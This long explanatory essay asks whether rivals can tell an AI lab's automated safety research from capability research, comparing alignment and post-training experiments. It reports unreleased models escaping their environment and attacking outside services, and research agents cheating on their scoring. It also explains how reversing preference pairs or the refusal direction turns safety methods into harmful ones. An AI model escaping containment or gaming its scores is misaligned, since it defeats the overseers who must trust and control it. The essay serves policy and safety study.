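# Can an AI safety research program be told apart from a capability program? Automated research, suspicious rivals and credible evidence

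## What a safety claim asserts, and who has to believe it

AI safety research aims to make AI systems do what their developers intend, or to limit the harm those systems can do. Capability research aims to make AI systems able to do more, or to do the same at lower cost. The companies that build the most capable systems do both, largely on the same chips and models. During 2025 and 2026 they handed a growing part of this work to AI agents, software in which a language model writes code, runs experiments and analyses the results over many steps. Researchers call this automated AI research. A safety claim is a developer's statement that its automated research program serves safety or defence. Competing governments and companies have reasons to doubt such claims, and several recent proposals for slowing AI development work only if somebody can check the claims.

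Suppose an American laboratory tells the Chinese government that 3,000 of its agents are working on alignment research, the part of safety research concerned with a system's aims and behaviour. The number is plausible. Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company also disclosed that about 12 percent of the computing power behind its AI-driven research went to safety work in a sample week in July. If the share of agents doing safety work was about the same, which may not be true, that would be about 3,600 agents.

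Chinese officials can find the large data centres in satellite images and get some idea of how hard they run from their power lines and cooling equipment. They can also read the papers that the laboratory publishes and test the models that it sells. Without espionage, they cannot read the agents' instructions or code, or the results that the laboratory keeps to itself. To an outsider, the 3,000 agents are a computing workload that occupies a number of chips for a period of time and uses a certain amount of power and network capacity.

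The number of chips a company has in use can reveal little about its safety measures. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, placed extra security restrictions on a new model called Astra, after early evidence that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in the following week the number of chips working on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent in the jobs that the company analysed. The number working on other models rose by 17.2 percent, which offset about 85 percent of the drop, so the total barely changed. A rival counting only busy chips would have missed the restriction, and would have missed its removal too.

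### The work and its vocabulary

Compute is the processing capacity that AI work uses, measured as the number of specialised chips multiplied by the time they run. Training uses compute to make a model. The developer feeds in large amounts of text and other data, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make its predictions slightly better. Post-training adjusts the weights further, using a smaller and more carefully chosen set of data. It often uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a scoring rule grades the attempt, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers use post-training both to teach a model to refuse help with a bioweapon and to teach it to write better software. Inference is running a finished model, whether to answer a customer's question or to operate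 an agent that spends a day on experiments.

Safety research and capability research both draw on all of this. The definitions separate them by purpose, which can't be observed directly in a chip's activity. A rival therefore has to infer whether it faces a sincere developer, whose program is what the developer says it is, or a racing developer, who uses the safety claim as cover for capability research.

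Measures of automation do not help with that inference, because they measure only the amount of labour. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test for whether agents have automated most of a laboratory's research and engineering. They have if giving up the agents would reduce the laboratory's productivity in software research more than laying off half of its software engineers and researchers would. A laboratory could pass this test whether its agents did only safety work or none at all.

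### How far automation had gone by November 2026

By the laboratories' own accounts, agents do a large part of the work and people still direct it. OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out clearly specified pieces of research under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, the agents' total running time had been below the humans' total working time. Over the preceding six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. Running time measures activity, and OpenAI warns that overall progress is probably slower than such numbers suggest. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

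Anthropic followed on 17 September with a prototype index. It rates each kind of research work on a scale from the research institute Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", the model completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Claude was at AL4 for 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. No measured area had reached AL5. Anthropic built the index from internal records, including Slack messages.

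Agents can do safety research, at least on problems with a clear score. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, describes a project in which Anthropic's models proposed and tested hypotheses on an open problem in AI safety. They achieved a 97 percent improvement in performance, against 23 percent for two human researchers given a similar amount of time, five to seven days. The experiment covered one problem, compared the models with only two people, and was run by the company that sells the models. Still, it makes the claim about the 3,000 agents believable as a description of what agents could be doing.

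Both companies measured themselves by methods they chose, and both had reasons to care how the numbers looked. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and OpenAI was arguing that the law should require every developer to track such figures.

The closest outside check so far appeared on 5 November. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, had about eleven weeks of Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff. It estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. Human researchers remained in control and used the models mainly as assistants.

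IFP notes that Epoch AI, working from outside the companies, saw no recent speed-up in AI capabilities as of August. This need not conflict with METR's finding, since METR studied a single company and had scores for its unreleased models. A rival government has, at best, the same access as Epoch. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* had argued in June that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring this requires direct evidence from within the companies.

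Few outsiders will see that evidence. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the nonprofit METR discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential details that could help other developers go faster. In a statement quoted in full in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check, but defended them for the same reason. METR, which saw the redacted evidence, reports that much of it had several plausible interpretations. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low,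 but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### Whether the figures separate safety from capability

These measures mostly do not separate safety research from capability research. OpenAI sorted its agents' output with another scheme from Epoch AI, which divides research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. An agent that writes a training script for an alignment experiment and an agent that writes one for a stronger model both count under building. The one exception in OpenAI's figures is a note that most of the Astra compute in its chart for 20 July to 6 August went to testing safety and security improvements. Those were reinforcement-learning runs on the company's newest class of model, and only the company's own label marks them as safety work. OpenAI adds that an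 automated AI researcher "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". A suspicious reader will notice that an automated safety researcher can just as well be an automated capability researcher.

Anthropic's scale measures how much a human supervises the work, so it too doesn't show what the work is for. The exception is a pair of compute shares from the sample week of 13 to 20 July. Safety received about 6 percent of all compute for AI research and development, and about 12 percent of the compute for the AI-driven part. Press accounts differ on what Anthropic counted as safety. Mint calls it "safety work", while *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary's Bloomberg report, calls it "safety monitoring". The difference matters because monitoring protects the company's own operations, and a company could devote a lot of compute to it while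 doing little alignment research. Anthropic passes every agent action through an automated monitor before execution, which amounted to more than a billion decisions in August. Neither news account gives the rule by which Anthropic sorted its computing jobs.

If the shares are accurate, 3,600 agents work on safety and about 26,000 do something else. The laboratory's statement to Beijing could be entirely true without easing the Chinese government's main worry.

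### The security dilemma

A state that feels unsafe takes steps to protect itself. Its neighbours can see its growing strength but not its intentions, so they arm in response, and the first state ends up no safer than before. The political scientist John Herz called this the security dilemma in 1950. It can arise even when no state wants a war. The dilemma is worst when the means of protection are also means of attack, because then rivals have something to fear even if a state describes its purpose honestly. An alignment program that runs on the same chips as a weapons-relevant capability program could well be such a case.

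Proposals for slowing AI down can cause the same alarm. IFP's plan for managing the risks of automated research recommends tighter controls on exports of AI chips and chip-making equipment, to extend the American lead and so gain time and leverage. The AI Futures Project, a research group that writes forecasts and policy proposals on advanced AI, favours limits on American laboratories partly because they would also slow China, by leaving Chinese companies with weaker American models to learn from or steal. Both groups give safety as their reason, and there is no cause to doubt them, but an official in Beijing will read the same documents as a program for keeping China behind.

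### Why the question became practical in 2026

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support international work on technical and governance tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast the most capable AI systems are developed. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, lists signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Thinking Machines and Safe Superintelligence, which he describes as the major Western laboratories.

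IFP reads three premises into the letter: that the companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would pose serious risks, and that an option to pace is a good response. It finds empirical support for the claim about automation and calls the other two hard to measure. The letter gives no specific justification for any of them. Some justification came that same month, when unreleased OpenAI models broke out of the closed environment where the company was running them and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was calling for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a similar appeal within days. President Trump dismissed the fears as "a hoax".

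Most plans for pacing AI development would let safety research continue. Under IFP's plan, regulators would specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks. Once a threshold was crossed, they would reward developers for moving chips and staff to other uses, including research that makes further automation safer. Some options in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* go further and would require developers to devote a set share of their compute to safety research. This is reasonable, because the time a slowdown gains is more valuable if somebody uses it to solve the problem that prompted the slowdown.

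But an exemption for safety research gives every developer a reason to describe its work that way. A sincere developer's description then becomes weaker evidence, because a racing developer would say the same thing. A complete halt avoids this problem because inspectors don't have to distinguish permitted research from forbidden research. The AI Futures Project raises the same difficulty about its own simplest option, a temporary pause in which all compute serves customers. It would like to allow safety research during the pause too, but expects trouble telling it apart from capability research.

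### Three audiences

A rival state needs to know whether the program will shift the balance of power, and how soon. It cares less about any particular experiment than about what the laboratory, or the laboratory's government, will be able to do in a year. The laboratory's sincerity today does not settle that, because somebody with the right access could give 3,000 agents new instructions in minutes, far faster than the same number of human alignment researchers could change fields. The rival state can also see less of the program than any other audience. To help governments see more of each other's programs, IFP urges American intelligence agencies to develop unilateral means of monitoring AI compute abroad, and urges Washington to use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

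A rival laboratory wants to know whether it will lose its place if it slows down while another carries on under a safety label. Anthropic gave this concern as its reason for wanting a verifiable mechanism that covers several laboratories in several countries. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* paraphrases the company as saying that a pause by one laboratory would simply change who leads. Competing engineers are best able both to judge a research log and to profit from it, which explains what was redacted from METR's assessment. A competitor can therefore hardly expect to see more than an intermediary's conclusion, and would want to know how independent the intermediary is. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that the companies give it access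 and free use of their models.

A home regulator has to establish whether the work is dangerous and whether the developer is following the rules. It can legally demand documents, question staff and protect whistleblowers. Clymer and colleagues want developers to tell their home governments quickly about any potentially catastrophic risk that emerges from AI-accelerated research. When they wrote, in 2025, the American and British government institutes assessed models only before external release and had no way to track the systems that laboratories used internally. The AI Futures Project expects even a home regulator with legal access to struggle to separate safety research from capability research, partly because the company knows more than the regulator and partly because most research will probably mix the two.

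A home regulator's verdict would also carry little weight abroad. In IFP's plan, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, would help lead the development of verification technology and also help American companies stop competitors from copying their models' capabilities.

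## Why the two kinds of research look alike while they are being done

Even an inspector who could read the agents' code would often struggle to tell which kind of research was under way. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes an experiment from August 2026 in which agents did alignment research almost entirely by themselves. The paper gives enough detail about the design to compare it with capability work step by step.

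### Agents doing alignment research

The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and their task was to train a known fault out of a small open model. There were ten faults, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful) and reward hacking (exploiting the way a task is scored instead of doing the task). For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research and the other agents' results, proposed a training method, wrote the code, and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one H200, an Nvidia data-centre chip. A separate program scored the trained model, and the agent moved on to its next idea.

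Chen and colleagues scored each method on three to five safety benchmarks, which are standard tests with automatic scoring. For each benchmark, they calculated the fraction of the possible improvement that the method achieved, (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline), so a method that raised a model from 0.6 to 0.8 achieved half. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these fractions, which is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement. Chen and colleagues also threw out any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions.

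For all ten faults, the top-ranked method beat the original model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The chosen methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, Chen and colleagues gave 28 people, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, up to eight hours each to devise a method. They paid the humans $150 an hour, while an agent cost about $4 an hour in model usage. The humans' 30 ideas covered seven of the faults, and the agents' best method for each of the seven did better, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The comparison favours the agents because the humans could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so some of the lead is luck.

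The agents did no better when they started from a human researcher's idea. A program full of well-known alignment specialists is more likely to be an alignment program, but a program that doesn't need specialists can be sincere without them, so a rival can't treat their absence as a sign of insincerity.

In a further test, a weaker model trained a stronger one. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. The agent could only write training data. Its best attempt used about 2,400 examples and brought the model's alignment score to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8. The score covered only the ten faults, so it is weak evidence of how safe the model was in other respects.

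The 97 percent and 23 percent that IFP reports come from an earlier experiment with a similar design. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, studied a stand-in for a future in which people must supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A weak model labels some training data, with mistakes, and a stronger model has to learn from those labels. The gap is the difference between the weak model's performance and what the stronger model would achieve with correct labels, and the reported figures are the share of it that a method recovers. If the weak model scored 60 percent and correct labels would take the stronger model to 80, recovering 23 percent of the gap would mean a score of about 65 percent, and recovering 97 percent would mean about 79. IFP calls the 97 percent a "performance improvement", which makes the gain sound larger than it is.

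The two human researchers reached 0.23 by tuning four published methods. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 after 800 agent-hours, for about $18,000. The agents had the humans' code to start from, and the chart in Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* begins at the human result. Wen and colleagues tried two of the agents' methods on new kinds of data. One worked for both mathematics and coding, and the other failed on coding. When they tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was half a point, within the noise.

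### The same job with a capability target

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, March 2026) gave agents a very similar job with a different goal. Each agent received a small open model, one chip, an internet connection and ten hours to raise the model's score on a single benchmark, for example in mathematics, coding, science or the use of software tools. The two projects overlap at every stage.

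**Chips.** The capability agents used an H100 and the alignment agents an H200, a later version of the same chip. Research at this small scale is typical. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that about half of the algorithmic innovations used in the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing capacity than eight H100s provide. Full-scale tests take far more, both for capability ideas and for safety methods meant for full-size models.

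**Base model.** Rank and colleagues started from models that had had no post-training, while Chen and colleagues started from models whose makers had already trained them to follow instructions. An observer could notice this difference, but it isn't a reliable mark of safety work, because the strong model in the weak-to-strong experiment was Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba that PostTrainBench also uses.

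**Research agents.** Opus 4.8, the model behind the August alignment agents, is also good at capability work. *TrainExplorer* (2026), a November paper on automated post-training, reports that the model raised the average PostTrainBench score of Qwen3-4B-Base from 4.5 to 30.8 percent. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised it to 36.5, and the version post-trained by Alibaba's team scored 44.8. The alignment agents' tools were not specific to safety either. Wen and colleagues found that a prescribed research workflow made their agents perform worse, so they supplied only general tools for training models, submitting results and sharing code. IFP uses the weak-to-strong result as evidence that AI systems are getting better at AI research in general. That is a fair reading, and it assumes that alignment research does not need separate skills.

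**Training code.** The PostTrainBench agents nearly always used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. The alignment agents used it too, along with preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Agents in both projects used LoRA, a technique that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

**Data.** Agents in both projects collected, filtered and reformatted public data sets. About three quarters of the alignment methods also used answers that the target model had generated itself. The logs of this work can also be training data. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes a way to generate many post-training tasks, record agents doing them, and train a model on the records to make it better at post-training. Wen and colleagues suggest using the logs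 of their alignment agents to train future agents, which would probably improve at capability work as well.

Both teams evaluated their models with Inspect, an open-source testing framework. The benchmark names differ, which gives a reader of the code a clue, but GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, appears in both projects. The PostTrainBench agents tried to raise the score on it, while Chen and colleagues used it to check that safety training had not damaged the model. Their check sets a minimum score but no maximum, so a method that made the model much better at arithmetic would pass.

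Both teams also had a language model read the agents' code for cheating. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of those agents had resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score. In PostTrainBench, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average score and also the most violations, 12 in 84 runs, most of them on the coding benchmark HumanEval. Both monitors checked whether the agents followed rules about data and models, and neither had to judge what the research was for.

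### Pointing the agents at capability

A laboratory could turn the August alignment agents into capability agents mainly by rewriting their briefing. The briefing has five parts: a definition of the fault, an explanation of the scoring, a list of the benchmarks with the model's current score on each, a notice that a hidden benchmark exists, and the rules. The laboratory would replace the fault with a skill and the safety benchmarks with tests of that skill. It could keep the same training budget, and reuse the survey of earlier research, the forum where agents share results and the leaderboard with new contents. Each attempt starts in a fresh session in which the agent reads the briefing, so the change would take effect with the next attempt. Chen and colleagues have published their code.

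New benchmarks take some work to prepare. The researchers read about 25 examples and 25 model answers by hand before admitting a safety benchmark. Ready-made tests are easier to find for capability, and Rank and colleagues took or adapted all seven of theirs from existing ones.

The alignment agents were not allowed to use distillation, in which a model learns from the output of a more capable one. A racing developer would probably want to drop this rule, because Rank and colleagues think that matching professionally post-trained models will probably require distillation, reinforcement learning or entirely new methods. Dropping it would prove little, though, because a sincere developer might also train a weaker model on the output of a strong, well-behaved one.

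The swap is this easy only where the research has a clear score. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that many important tasks in alignment research are vague and hard to supervise. On such tasks, agents could produce convincing results with errors that neither people nor other agents notice, and a laboratory could wrongly conclude that its next model was safe. Research on these tasks would look less like capability work, because nobody would be trying to raise a benchmark score. A careful laboratory would also be slowest to hand this research over to agents, so if a rival hears about thousands of alignment agents, most of them are likely to be doing the kind that most resembles capability research.

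### Two job records

Suppose a rival obtained the records of one job from each project. The table uses details the two teams published about an alignment agent's method for reducing sycophancy and a session in which Claude Opus 4.5 trained a model to write Python functions.

| Field | Safety job | Capability job |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | One H200 | One H100 |
| Time | About 30 minutes of training | 9 hours 20 minutes, including several training runs |
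| Starting model | Qwen3.5-2B, already trained to follow instructions | Gemma-3-4B, with no post-training |
| Method | Preference optimisation with LoRA | Supervised fine-tuning with LoRA |
| Training data | Public instructions and the model's own answers | Public coding examples, 30,000 in the last run |
| Output | New model weights | New model weights |
| Benchmarks | SycophancyEval and ELEPHANT, with MMLU, GSM8K and IFEval as checks | HumanEval |
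| Project name | Whatever the developer enters | Whatever the developer enters |

The chips and the running times differ only because the two teams set different budgets. Rank and colleagues could have allowed 30 minutes, and Chen and colleagues could have allowed ten hours. The starting models differ for reasons of experimental design, and either method can serve either purpose. The remaining differences are the data and the benchmarks, which are entries in a configuration file, and a racing developer could give a coding data set a neutral name.

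The training record might not list the benchmarks. In the August experiment, a separate program evaluated the models, so the training job did not need to list the tests. Reading the training data would show which run was which in this case, because one set consists of a model standing by its answers under pressure and the other of programming exercises. But that takes much deeper access than a job record provides. From outside the building, a rival would see one busy chip in each case. Scher concludes that inspectors could not enforce most realistic definitions of forbidden research simply by classifying what chips are doing.

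### Four kinds of safety work and their twins

Post-training against benchmarks may be an extreme case, but other safety work has capability twins as well.

In reinforcement learning, training for honesty and training for coding differ mainly in the grader. To train honesty, a developer can ask the model a neutral question to find out what it treats as true, ask again with pressure to say otherwise, and reward it for giving the same answer. To train coding, the developer runs the model's program against tests and rewards it for passing. The same software generates attempts, collects scores and adjusts the weights in both cases.

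Preference optimisation, a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning, makes the likeness exact, because the whole training objective fits on one line. For a prompt x, a better answer A and a worse answer B, training reduces the quantity

−log σ( β · [ log( p(A|x) / p₀(A|x) ) − log( p(B|x) / p₀(B|x) ) ] )

Here p is the probability the model in training gives to an answer, p₀ is the probability the original model gave to it, β is a constant (0.1 in the sycophancy job), and σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The quantity falls as the model shifts probability from B to A. In the sycophancy job, x contains a question, the model's first answer and a challenge from the user, such as "Are you sure?" In A the model stands by its answer, and in B it gives in. For coding, x would be a programming problem, A a program that passes the tests and B one that fails. The formula and the code that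 implements it would not change.

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model between its input and its output. An auditor might train a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to detect whether the model treats a statement as true, and so catch it lying. One of the best weak-to-strong methods, which recovered 0.93 of the gap, used such a probe to decide which of the weak teacher's labels to trust. Engineers could use the same technique to clean any unreliable training data. An auditor who wants to know which components produce a deceptive answer switches them off one at a time to see what changes. An engineer who wants a smaller model that is cheaper to run does the same to find components it can do without. Their work diverges at the end, when the engineer uses the results to shrink the model instead of to explain its behavior.

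Scalable oversight is research on how people can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check. It closely resembles research on reward models, which predict the answers that people would prefer and so supply the score for reinforcement learning. The weak-to-strong experiment could be classed as either. In its main task, a model learned from flawed labels to pick the better of two chat answers, and part of the test data came from RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. The other two tasks were to judge whether a mathematical solution or a computer program was correct. A model that does this reliably can provide the reward for training better mathematical and programming models. Anthropic's attempt to apply the method to Sonnet 4 used data about which answers people found more helpful, so if it had worked, the company would have had a better way to train a helpful chatbot.

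Some safety researchers deliberately build models that misbehave, to test whether audits catch them and whether later training removes the fault. They can use the same tools as researchers who fix faults. If someone swapped A and B in the sycophancy job, the same script would train a model to give in to its users. One of the alignment agents' methods against jailbreaks was to edit the direction in a model's internal activity that governs refusal, and the opposite edit makes the model refuse less. Researchers use such models to find out how much harm a model could do without its safeguards, and an attacker would want the same models for their abilities.

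The size of a misbehaving model gives some indication of why it was built, since a small, weak model that has learned to deceive is of little use to anyone except researchers. But a small model is a poor test of whether an audit would catch a highly capable deceiver, so sincere researchers also have good reason to build the dangerous version.

### How learning from human feedback became a product method

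The best-known case of overlap is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which began with a safety problem. People find it hard to write a scoring rule that captures what they want, and a system that maximises a flawed rule can score well while doing something nobody asked for. In 2017 Paul Christiano and other researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to learn the rule from people instead. A person compares two attempts and picks the better one, a reward model learns to predict these choices, and reinforcement learning then trains the system to score well with the reward model. Christiano eventually ran OpenAI's language model alignment team (Filan, 2021).

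In 2022 OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to turn GPT-3 into a model that followed instructions, and at the end of that year it released ChatGPT, also trained with RLHF. Customers wanted a model that did what they asked, so companies had as much use for the method as alignment researchers did. Meta trained Llama 2-Chat, released in 2023, on more than 1.4 million human comparisons of model responses.

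People who work on alignment still disagree about whether RLHF research sped up AI capabilities. Christiano defended the research in an online essay, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He thought RLHF made little commercial difference at the time, because imitation learning, in which a model copies good examples, worked nearly as well, and cruder techniques could fix many of the obvious problems. But he did not think all RLHF research helped alignment, and he wanted researchers to work on real alignment problems instead of treating progress in RLHF as progress in alignment.

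One commenter was baffled by this so soon after the success of ChatGPT, which the commenter thought differed from GPT-3 in little except RLHF. The commenter guessed that ChatGPT had advanced capabilities as much as about $10 billion of extra research investment would have, by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation, and credited RLHF with most of that. The comparison with GPT-3 is loose, because ChatGPT also ran on a newer model and offered anyone a free chat window, and both probably contributed to its success.

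In a reply under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano thought someone else would probably have developed the method. In his account, John Schulman's team built ChatGPT, and Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist who had turned to language models after GPT-3, would have found RLHF or something equally good anyway. This is plausible, since the commercial need was strong, but it doesn't show how much later that would have happened, and people who worry about speeding up AI care about a delay of a year or two.

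Others argue that companies will develop RLHF regardless, because they need it for their products, so safety researchers should work on the problems it leaves unsolved, such as models that learn to win approval instead of doing what people want. Training on human preferences can indeed make a model more sycophantic, and sycophancy was one of the ten faults that the August agents had to fix.

An inspector who visited OpenAI in 2018 and concluded that its human-feedback research was meant to advance alignment would have been right. But knowing this would not have helped the inspector predict that four years later the method would be part of one of the industry's most successful products.

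## Measuring how far safety results also raise capability

A rival that cannot tell the purpose of research by watching it could wait and test the results. If a new training method makes a model more honest and leaves its programming ability unchanged, the method looks like the product of safety research. If it makes the model slightly more honest and much better at programming, the developer's claim to be doing safety research is harder to believe. Capability spillover, which many papers call a capability externality, is the capability gain that safety research produces as a by-product.

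### The safety-capabilities ratio

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) compares an existing model with two improved versions that do equally well on a safety test. One is as capable as the original and the other is more capable. The paper counts only the first as a clear gain in safety, because a more capable model makes fewer mistakes but can also do more damage if somebody misuses it or loses control of it.

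They asked safety researchers to show that their work improves the balance between safety and capabilities, which they called a safety-capabilities ratio. For each method, a researcher would measure how much it improves the safety goal and how much it changes something that tracks general capability, such as accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test. Chen and colleagues in effect took both measurements in the August 2026 experiment with alignment agents. Adding a maximum score to their checks for damage would have turned those checks into a test for spillover.

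Safety and capability gains are easier to measure than to combine into a ratio. If a method adds 10 points to an honesty score and 2 points to a coding score, the ratio is 5. On a harder coding test, the same method might add 1 point, and the ratio would be 10. If a method adds nothing to capability, the ratio is undefined. Hendrycks and Mazeika used the word "ratio" loosely, and advised cautious researchers to look for methods that barely affect general capability.

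Test scores are also a poor proxy for danger. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a model of how fast AI development should go, expresses danger as a hazard, the chance per month of a catastrophe given that none has happened yet. According to the paper, nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research lowers this hazard. The other half of the ratio is no better established. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) assumes a spillover of 0.2 in some of its scenarios.

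### The Safetywashing study

Two years after the ratio appeared, *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined which safety tests a developer could do better on just by training a stronger model. The title refers to presenting a capability gain as progress on safety.

They first collected scores for 27 base models, which had no chat training, and 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks covering mathematics, medicine, common sense and general knowledge. They then rescaled each benchmark to the same average and spread, and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differ most. A model's capability score is its total under those weights. This score accounted for 70.8 percent of the variation in benchmark scores among the chat models and 78.3 percent among the base models.

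Finally, they ranked the models by capability score and by each safety test, then calculated how well each safety ranking agreed with the capability ranking. They reversed the safety scores where necessary so that a higher score always meant a safer model.

Five invented models show how the calculation works. All the scores in this table are made up.

| Invented model | Maths | Knowledge | Capability score | Truthful answers | Jailbreaks resisted |
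|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 20 | 50 | −1.62 | 35 | 90 |
| W | 30 | 45 | −1.43 | 30 | 55 |
| X | 40 | 60 | 0.00 | 50 | 70 |
| Y | 50 | 70 | 1.12 | 65 | 80 |
| Z | 60 | 75 | 1.93 | 60 | 65 |

Model V's maths score is 1.41 standard deviations below the average of the five models, and its knowledge score is 0.88 below. When only two capability tests are used and their scores rise together, principal component analysis weights them equally, so the capability score is the sum of the two standardized scores divided by √2. For V, that is (−1.41 − 0.88) / √2, or −1.62.

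The Spearman correlation compares two rankings. It equals 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. On truthful answers, V and W swap places, and so do Y and Z. The squared differences add up to 4, so the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. On jailbreaks, the weakest model comes first and the strongest comes fourth. The squared differences add up to 26, so the correlation is −0.3.

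In this invented example, a developer could raise its score for truthful answers by training a bigger model, but it could not count on that to improve resistance to jailbreaks. The jailbreak finding is fragile, though, because removing model V changes the correlation from −0.3 to +0.4.

### Which safety measures rose with capability

Ren and colleagues judged what counts as a high correlation by comparing capability benchmarks with each other. Pairs of these benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 percent, so they did not regard a safety test that correlated about as strongly with capability as measuring anything very different from it. They called any correlation below 40 percent low. These are some of their results for chat models.

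| Safety measure | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives good answers in a conversation | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answers graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoids social stereotypes | 28.5% |
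| Calibration error | States confidence that matches its accuracy | 20.1% |
| GCG | Resists computer-generated jailbreaks | −28.4% |
| Sycophancy | Does not echo the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for bioweapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. The benchmarks include QuALITY and GPQA because researchers use them in scalable oversight experiments. The results were similar with training compute in place of the capability score. TruthfulQA's correlation with compute was 83.1 percent.

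Whether a safety property seems to rise with capability can depend on the formula used to measure it. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Many researchers measure calibration with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, where lower is better. A model that always gives 90 percent confidence and is right 90 percent of the time scores 0.09, while one that always gives 60 percent confidence and is right 60 percent of the time scores 0.24. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the more accurate model gets the better score. Ren and colleagues found a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy for the Brier score, and 20.1 percent for a formula that leaves out this effect of accuracy.

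These correlations help a suspicious rival interpret a developer's announcements. If a laboratory credits its safety program for a higher TruthfulQA score, the rival can reply that a larger model would probably have achieved the same. An improvement in sycophancy is better evidence of safety work, because in 2024 ordinary progress made that score worse, so the improvement probably took deliberate work.

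But the correlation compares different finished models, so it doesn't measure spillover, which is what changes when a developer applies one method to one model. If a laboratory found a way to resist jailbreaks that also made training much cheaper, the correlation between jailbreak tests and capability would not reveal the saving.

Ren and colleagues also noticed that the field tends to accept anything from a safety team or a well-known safety researcher as safety research. A rival that judged a program by its staff would make the same mistake.

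### What later studies confirmed and disputed

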